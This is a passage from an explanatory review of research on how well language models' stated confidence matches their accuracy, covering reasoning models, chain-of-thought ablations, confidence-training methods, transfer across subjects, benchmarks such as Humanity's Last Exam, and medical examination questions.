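| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

The reasoning model had lower ECE in three of the four pairs with phrases but in only one with bare probabilities, although GLM-Z1's increase there comes almost entirely from its lower accuracy. AUROC rose in all four pairs, by 0.07 to 0.15. On TriviaQA, AUROC also rose consistently, and ECE fell by small to moderate amounts.

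The difference may be partly because the phrases cap confidence. The top phrase counts as 95%, whereas a model that writes its own number can give 99% or 100%. Plain percentages from a reasoning model should therefore rank answers better than those from an ordinary model, but they may not be more realistic.

Qwen3 allows the cleanest comparison because the same weights can answer with thinking on or off. When the model expressed its confidence in phrases, turning thinking on lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose by less than three points. This is good evidence that the advantage comes partly from the chain of thought itself, not only from different training.

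### Which parts of the chain matter

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and asked the model for an answer and a confidence based on what remained. They used GPT-4.1 to edit out hedging phrases such as "I think", or to cut every passage that didn't directly support the final answer, which removed the alternatives and the backtracking. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
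|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Accuracy hardly changed in the edited versions, so the increases in ECE came from higher confidence. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE the most. Removing explicit reflection on confidence had little effect, which suggests that the model's confidence depends mainly on how its work on the question went.

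However, the editing removed doubts and alternatives as well as the structure of the reasoning. In a published example, the question is which country awards the Order of the Elephant. The full chain proposes Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and expresses some doubt. The edited chain has only a few sentences in favour of Denmark and no doubts. Such a one-sided text gives a model less reason for caution, however the text was produced. The experiment shows that the model's confidence responds to the doubts and alternatives in its chain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

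Removing the hedging phrases worsened calibration but improved how well the model's confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Without the hedges, the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 95% or 65%, and those at 95% were generally right. The hedges apparently lowered its confidence towards a realistic level, but they also lowered it for many correct answers. A fitted correction could bring confidence back to that level without the hedges.

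Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, below GLM-Z1's 0.209, and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. The baseline for these comparisons is a two-turn prompt, which usually did worse than the main experiment's single-turn prompt. Against the single-turn prompt, most of the gains remain but are smaller, and Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA falls from 0.720 to 0.696. Solved examples can also change confidence regardless of the reasoning they show, and a comparison with examples of straightforward reasoning would have tested for this.

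### Confidence before and after thinking

If thinking produces information about whether an answer is right, confidence should become more informative between the start of the chain and its end. *CALIBER* trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state a confidence at both points. The training target for the first was the share of 32 attempts at the problem that succeeded, and for the second it was whether the particular answer was correct. With $c_i$ for the correctness of attempt $i$ (1 or 0) and $\hat p(x)$ for the share of successful attempts on question $x$, the training reward for a properly formatted response was

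$$R_i = c_i + 1 + \left[1 - (p_{\text{pre},i} - \hat p(x))^2\right] + \left[1 - (p_{\text{post},i} - c_i)^2\right].$$

The added 1 rewards the correct format, and the two bracketed terms penalise errors in each confidence, as the Brier score does. The training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows the average confidence of the trained models before and after thinking.

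| Model and questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.785 → 0.835 | 0.626 → 0.545 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.641 → 0.813 | 0.514 → 0.540 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.936 → 0.868 | 0.912 → 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.899 → 0.797 | 0.885 → 0.525 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.890 → 0.648 | 0.888 → 0.504 |

In every row, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is much larger after thinking. For example, the 7B model had to work out how many people each flu patient infects per round if 196 people are ill after two rounds. It set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 instead of a whole number, and answered 14. Its confidence dropped from 0.8 before thinking to 0.3 afterwards.

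The 30B model's figures probably exaggerate the contribution of thinking. Its confidence before thinking was near 0.9 on all three sets, although its accuracy ranged from 57% to 82%, so training had not made that first estimate informative. The researchers explain that estimates made before thinking tend to collapse to a few values unless training begins with them alone. They trained the 7B model this way for 400 steps and the 30B model for 100. The 7B model's confidence before thinking did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

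Training each confidence on its own target also helped outside mathematics. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the ECE of the final confidence was higher on all three other question sets for both models. For the 30B model on TriviaQA, the swap raised it from 0.111 to 0.256.

*CALIBER* also reports a less favourable result for reasoning models. When training rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, the 7B model reached 78.9% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.211. These figures add up to 1, so the model must have claimed almost complete certainty every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.644 before this training to 0.502, and the 30B model's fell from 0.609 to 0.528. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model's stated confidence useless, even as its reasoning improves. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested did not show this collapse, perhaps because the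 responses rewarded in their training did not usually include a stated confidence.

### More thinking by the same model

Yoon and colleagues ran two experiments on the length of thinking. In one, they cut each chain of thought at ten evenly spaced points after the start and asked the model for an answer and a confidence at each. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily as the chain got longer, while their accuracy on the factual questions stayed about the same. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

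The other experiment added "Wait," at the end of a finished chain to make the model continue, but this did not reliably improve the Brier score. The two results are compatible because extending a finished chain may only repeat checks that a chain cut off halfway would lack.

Mei and colleagues varied the amount of thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, the two of their four models that allowed it. They used o3-mini's low, medium and high settings, and gave Claude thinking budgets of roughly the same size in tokens. Their abstract states that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Averaged over the five question sets, however, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, and the effect differed between sets:

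- On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high and ECE fell by 5.5.
- On StrategyQA, which requires implicit reasoning steps, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, the short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on GPQA rose by about five points while accuracy rose by eleven. The lower ECE then came from better answers, because the rise in confidence alone would have increased it. On SimpleQA, confidence rose with little gain in accuracy. Thinking can produce more text in favour of a guess, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

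Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model answered wrongly at all three reasoning depths. ECE on these questions rose by seven points for o3-mini and by two for Claude between the low and high settings. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in their mistakes.

Confidence did rise, but a set of only wrong answers cannot by itself show that calibration got worse. Accuracy in such a set is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model that thinks briefly gives 50% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 50 right. After thinking longer, it gives 80% confidence to each and gets 80 right, including the original 50. The model is perfectly calibrated both times, but ECE on the 20 questions it got wrong both times rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

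Grouping answers by confidence avoids this problem. In the pooled results of Mei and colleagues, more answers had 90% to 95% confidence at higher reasoning settings, and a smaller share of those answers was right. This is direct evidence of growing overconfidence in that range, but it is little evidence about ranking. Deeper reasoning also left more responses without a readable answer or confidence, especially on GPQA, so the results for each setting do not cover exactly the same questions.

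### A weak case for "calibration drift"

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (June 2026) proposes that ECE falls and then rises as a model reasons longer. Its theoretical argument assumes that the model settles on an answer at the start and never changes it, so extra reasoning can only add confidence. The researchers acknowledge that real models can revise their answers.

The experiment used 47 questions designed to trap a careless reader, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The researchers set its "budget" only through the wording of the prompt, which ranged from asking for a direct answer to asking for several approaches and a check. Only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) were usable.

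| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 |

The reported ECE was lowest with the most reasoning, which is the opposite of the proposed late rise. The ECE figures cannot be right as they stand, because in every row they are smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is mathematically impossible. If the gaps are correct, average confidence stayed between 95% and 99%, and heavy reasoning halved overconfidence by making more answers correct. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that long reasoning harms calibration.

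### Agreement with experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested a much finer range of budgets, giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash between 0 and 24,576 tokens for thinking. They used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the model to predict the hidden label. They did the same with 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

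On the climate statements, the model's accuracy was 41.7% without thinking. It peaked at 45.0% with 64 to 192 thinking tokens, dropped to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% with the full budget. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think, and it was 62.2% with the full budget.

Thinking also pushed the average predicted label further above the experts' average. The researchers scored the climate labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). The average prediction was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of thinking. For the cancer hazards, it was 15.6% too high without thinking and 35.6% too high with 320 tokens.

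The "loss of calibration" that Lacombe and colleagues report is a different property from the one that ECE measures. The IPCC's label describes the evidence and agreement behind a scientific finding, and the experiment did not ask the model how likely its own answer was to be correct. Suppose the model labels a statement "high confidence" where the experts chose "medium", and gives a 40% probability that this label is correct. If about 40% of the labels it gives that probability are correct, the model is calibrated, even though its labels are often wrong and tend to be too high.

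Conversely, a model could reproduce every expert label and still misstate the probability that its labels match. The cancer categories correspond even less well to levels of confidence, because the lowest one, "probably not carcinogenic", means that a substance is judged safe rather than that evidence is lacking.

The results show that extra thinking can lead a model to overrate scientific evidence, which matters to anyone who asks it how well established a claim is. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the early gain of 3.3 points (ten statements) could be chance. The drop to 35.7% is larger, but that figure is the lowest among many thinking budgets tested, so chance may have exaggerated it.

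When Gemini 2.5 Flash could search the web, its accuracy on the climate labels rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the search found the confidence labels themselves, which the published reports print directly after each statement.

### Different prompts and a second look

Changing the prompt has much less effect on reasoning models than on ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues compared a plain request for an answer and a confidence with three prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis, a confidence at each step, or five guesses. Averaged over their four models, accuracy and calibration were nearly the same with all four prompts. This makes sense for the step-by-step prompts, since a reasoning model works in steps anyway. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became less accurate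 and less well calibrated when asked for five guesses.

They had more success with a separate review. A new session of the same model received the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and stated its confidence in that answer but could not change it. The review prompt had three versions. The neutral one asked for a confidence, a stricter one asked the model to find flaws first, and the strictest also withheld the original confidence. The researchers tested three models on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA.

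On average, the neutral review raised ECE slightly, so a fresh session alone was not enough to reduce overconfidence. Both requests to find flaws lowered average ECE, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, but Claude got worse. The share of Claude's answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled after review. Claude was the best calibrated before the review, so it had less room to improve.

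Asking for criticism may lower confidence in every answer, even if the reviewers find no real flaws. On SimpleQA, where all the models were right less than 40% of the time, that alone would reduce ECE a great deal. A general lowering would also explain why the strictest review raised ECE on StrategyQA, where accuracy was much higher. AUROC would distinguish this effect from reviewers finding real flaws, but the study reports only ECE and maximum calibration error, so it does not show that they found any. For models that hide their chain of thought, the researchers had to ask for the reasoning as part of the answer, and that account may differ from the reasoning the model used.

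### Why confidence stays high after training

The commercial models in these tests date from late 2024 and early 2025. More recent evidence comes mainly from small open models and suggests that they are still overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) collected ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

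The researchers call this starting distribution a confidence prior, and they explain why reinforcement learning has trouble changing it. Training can only reward a confidence value that the model actually writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it writes value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the score $\eta_i$ behind that value is

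$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards a confidence value it rarely writes, even when that value would be much better than the usual one. For example, if the model answers a set of questions correctly half the time and the reward is minus the squared error, a confidence of 0.5 earns −0.25 on average and a confidence of 0.95 earns about −0.45. If the model writes 0.5 in 1% of its responses and 0.95 in the rest, the push towards 0.5 is about 0.002. If it wrote each value half the time, the push would be 25 times as strong.

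Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and CalibSFT replaces the confidence written in each response with the average of the overall success rate and that response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not). If 30 attempts succeed, correct responses get a confidence of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and incorrect ones get (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning of correct responses only. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight sets of mathematics questions and eight general ones.

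| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| Reward for correct answers and Brier score | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then the same combined reward | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |

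Rewarding correct answers alone changed ranking little here, whereas ranking collapsed in *CALIBER*, but it left the model just as overconfident. Adding the Brier score to the reward helped a great deal. The paper's discussion of its training curves says that this reward lowers ECE without improving AUROC, but its averages show AUROC on mathematics rising from 0.719 to 0.824. The initial concentration of confidence seems to limit the improvement from this reward, but not prevent it.

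After training with the combined reward but without CalibSFT, the model's accuracy was still 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. On the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's ECE was lower with CalibSFT at every thinking-token budget tested. With 10,000 tokens, ECE was 0.110 with CalibSFT and 0.227 without it, at similar accuracy.

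## Whether calibration carries over from one subject to another

A model can be well calibrated on science trivia and badly calibrated on law questions for reasons other than the subject. Question sets also differ in difficulty, answer format and the quality of their answer keys, and any of these can change measured calibration even if the model behaves the same way.

### What differs besides the subject

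Difficulty has the most obvious effect. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every answer, whatever the question:

| Question set | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | underconfident by 15 points |
| Medium | 80% | calibrated |
| Hard | 50% | overconfident by 30 points |

On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, this model would have an ECE of 0.075, which is lower than on either set alone because the opposite errors cancel.

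The number of options matters because it determines how often a guess succeeds. If a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 80% with two options, 70% with four and about 60% when it has to write its own answer. If its stated confidence is always 85%, it is overconfident by 5, 15 and about 25 points respectively, although its ability is the same in all three cases.

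Calibration can depend as much on the kind of judgement a question requires as on its subject. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on predictions about future research. On multiple-choice questions about mechanisms, ECE was 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models had to judge whether an advance was feasible, every model's ECE was between 0.16 and 0.31.

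Errors in the answer key make a model look overconfident. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from one expert-level test had a wrong or unphysical reference answer. At that error rate, a model that is truly right 90% of the time would match the key on about 76% of questions, so its 90% confidence would seem 14 points too high.

Finally, the model may have been trained on a published question set and its answers. Its accuracy on that set is then higher than it would be on new questions, and confidence that matches this accuracy may be too high elsewhere.

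### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues found that calibration can vary a lot between datasets. For the three multiple-choice datasets (SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR), they asked models for a probability for every option and scored the option with the highest probability. For the other three, they asked for a single confidence. The table gives averages calculated from the study's results for each model, where negative numbers mean underconfidence.

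| Question set | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | ECE, reasoning models | ECE, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science trivia | 96% | −5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 94% | −12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | +10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles | 59% | +25 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| LifeEval, predicted lifespans | 53% | +7 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| HaluEval, supplied answers | 52% | +17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

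The overall figure of nine points of overconfidence depends heavily on this mix, because BoolQ and HaluEval supply about two thirds of the questions.

OpenAI's o3 behaved much like the fixed-confidence model in the example above. Its average confidence was between 81% and 83% on BoolQ, LSAT-AR and SciQ, while its accuracy was 86%, 97% and 98%, respectively. Its ECE was 0.04 on BoolQ and 0.15 on the other two.

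Difficulty does not fully explain the differences in calibration between subjects. The models were almost equally accurate on SciQ and SAT-EN, but more than twice as underconfident on SAT-EN. This may be because reading questions ask for the "best" description of a passage, so the wrong options seem partly right and the models give them some of the probability.

In HaluEval, unlike the other tests, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied. About half of these answers were false, and "accuracy" is the share that were true. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found tends to raise confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, compared with 60% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

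On LSAT-AR, the models divide more sharply by accuracy than by the labels "reasoning" and "chat". Four models got at least 95% of the puzzles right. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model although it can think before it answers. The other seven, including two Claude models that the study counts as reasoning models, averaged 37%. The two Claude models' scores suggest that they ran without their optional thinking mode. Average confidence was 94% in the accurate group and 78% in the other, a gap of 16 points, compared with 59 points for accuracy. The reasoning models' lower ECE on this set therefore came mostly from solving the puzzles. The set is small because the researchers kept only the 86 of 230 questions for which every model gave a usable response.

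### Changing only the difficulty

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability. If $q_i(s)$ is the chance that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, then a guess of $k$ for someone who has reached age $a$ is within $r$ years with probability

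$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr).$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$.

When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect, and psychologists have known about it in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it doesn't require a general bias towards overconfidence.

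Reasoning models were much better calibrated here, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models. Accuracy cannot be the reason, since their guesses scored only slightly higher on average (54.2% against 52.8%). Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success as questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means it does not fall at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

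Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. It found almost no such signs in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, yet their ECEs were only 0.04 and 0.06, so memorization probably does not explain the whole advantage.

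### ConfidenceBench and its random baseline

To rule out memorised questions, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 new ones and kept them private. They tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, three times each. All the questions have four options, and they fall into four equal groups:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it;
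- arithmetic in which one rounding error gives a wrong option;
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book;
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The main measure is the Brier score, and the baseline is a random guesser that truthfully states 25%. It is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score is

$$0.25\,(1-0.25)^2 + 0.75\,(0.25)^2 = 0.1875.$$

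Five configurations scored worse than the random-guessing baseline, but this baseline is a poor test of calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.21 is also worse than the baseline. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores well because the answers are usually wrong, which makes the outcome fairly predictable. A fairer reference is the score each model would get by always stating its own accuracy $a$, which is $a(1-a)$. The table adds this score for the three best configurations and the five that scored worse than the baseline.

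| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
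| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its own constant baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than theirs, and two other models did about as well as theirs.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone hardly support this, because it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and the scores vary by about 0.01 between runs. The comparison with the constants is more convincing. Claude's confidence improved on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, so Gemini owed more of its score to accuracy.

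Calibration also varied across the four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word lookup but slightly underconfident on unknowable facts. On unknowable facts, the stronger models tended to give 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%.

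### Expert-level questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts in dozens of fields. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, based on the models' stated confidence. The error is in percentage points and cannot be compared directly with the ECEs above. The table also includes model names from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists results as of May 2026, and an older figure from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

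| Entry | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |
| Second most accurate, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 |

The best accuracy more than doubled in just over a year, while the leading model's calibration error fell by only 11 points. The second and third rows have almost the same accuracy but errors of 20 and 51, so good calibration on these questions is possible without higher accuracy. Newer models are even more accurate, with Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answering 80.2% of HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

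The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The organisers didn't use later models to select questions, but those models probably share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

Wrong answer keys also exaggerate measured overconfidence. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 HLE questions, confirming 668 as they stood, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. On text questions whose wording or answer they had corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. The two changes are nearly equal, which suggests that the model's confidence stayed about the same and mainly the marking changed. On the full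 set, calibration error fell from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6, so bad keys explain some of the measured overconfidence, but much remains. Human experts made the final decisions, but the checkers also used answers from leading models as supporting evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give.

A model can have a low calibration error on such a test and still make many false claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

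### Moving a correction or a prompt to another subject

A correction fitted on one subject can worsen calibration on another if the model is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. Michael and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had an average confidence of 90% on the logic puzzles in LSAT-AR but answered only 38% correctly. On the science trivia in SciQ, both figures were about 95%. Subtracting 51 points from every confidence would remove the model's average overconfidence on LSAT-AR but make it 52 points underconfident on SciQ.

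Corrections transfer better between sets with similar errors. For five open models, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling, the two-constant correction, on one of three question sets and applied it to all three. The method then rewrote each answer with hedging phrases to match the corrected confidence, and three language models rated how confident the new text sounded. The table shows the average reduction in ECE when the original confidence came from agreement among 20 responses.

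| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction transferred from another subject improved calibration, and some worked better than the one fitted on the test's own subject. According to the paper, a set with weak or inconsistent errors gives the fitting procedure little to learn from, so a stronger correction from another subject can work better if the errors in both subjects are in the same direction.

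Thresholds for deciding when to answer seem to transfer less well. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on MMLU that limited the error rate, then applied them to ARC's science questions. One model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold came from ARC itself, and two other models answered none, so the transferred thresholds erred on the side of caution. The paper also reports that transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA failed completely, but thresholds fitted on TriviaQA itself failed as well, so transfer was not the only problem.

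Learned predictors of correctness also show limited transfer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that a predictor trained on records of AI agents at work transferred reasonably well, especially between tasks with similar reasoning. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found no consistent benefit from applying probes trained in one area to another among factual recall, logic and mathematics, although probes did transfer between sets within the same area.

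The way a model reasoned may matter more than the topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within every chosen group $g$ as well as overall:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\; g) = p.$$

Their procedure repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, and replaces that confidence with the accuracy observed there. For Qwen3-8B, they corrected confidence by topic and then looked at computer-security answers with 70% to 80% confidence. Average confidence (76.1%) and accuracy (74.7%) were close. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the chain of thought included several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it did not.

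On four question sets, adding groups based on features of the reasoning, such as signs of doubt, lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics. A correction that uses signs of doubt may therefore carry over better to new subjects than one based only on the subject, though this experiment did not test it on a subject absent from the fitting data.

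The evidence about prompts is less direct, but it is also a reason for caution. The several-guesses prompt of Xiong and colleagues and the strictest review prompt of Mei and colleagues each improved calibration on some question sets and worsened it on others. A prompt that mainly lowers confidence will look as if it improves calibration on any hard set and worsens it on any easy one.

### Assessing a new domain

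Someone who wants to use a model's confidence in a new domain needs to measure it there. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Collect questions from the intended use, in the same answer format, and keep them unpublished. Have a second expert check the key, including a random sample of the answers marked correct. Checking only the model's confident "errors" would bias the corrections in its favour.
2. Before blaming the subject for a difference from another domain, compare questions of similar difficulty. Judge difficulty by the results of people or other models. Selecting questions by the tested model's own mistakes would exaggerate its overconfidence.
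3. Report uncertainty intervals. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±8 points with 100 questions and ±3.5 with 500. If several questions share a passage or a case, resample them as a group, because their errors are related.
4. Choose subgroups in advance, by topic, question type and difficulty, and report confidence and accuracy for each. A subgroup of 50 questions has an interval of about ±11 points, and among 20 subgroups one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance on average.
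5. Set aside part of the questions to fit a local correction. On the rest, compare the raw confidence, any correction brought from another domain and the local one, using the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE.

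## Medical examination questions

Medical licensing and specialist examinations provide thousands of multiple-choice questions with answer keys, which makes medicine a convenient field for calibration research. Studies often use MedQA, which includes questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MedMCQA, which comes from medical examinations in India. Most of the studies measure stated confidence, the only kind that a doctor or patient using a chatbot can easily get.

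### One hundred questions per specialty

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. In the first prompt, they told the model that it was an experienced physician and asked for an explanation and an answer option. In the second, they repeated the question and the model's answer and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). They computed ECE within each specialty and averaged the 20 results.

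| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 97.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 98.4% |

The last column adds accuracy and ECE to give the highest possible average confidence. A model reaches this limit if it is overconfident at every confidence level. The study describes Gemini 2.5 as overconfident, so it may have reported near-certain confidence for almost every answer. GPT-5-nano was four points less accurate than GPT-5-mini but had nearly the same ECE, so its average confidence was probably lower too.

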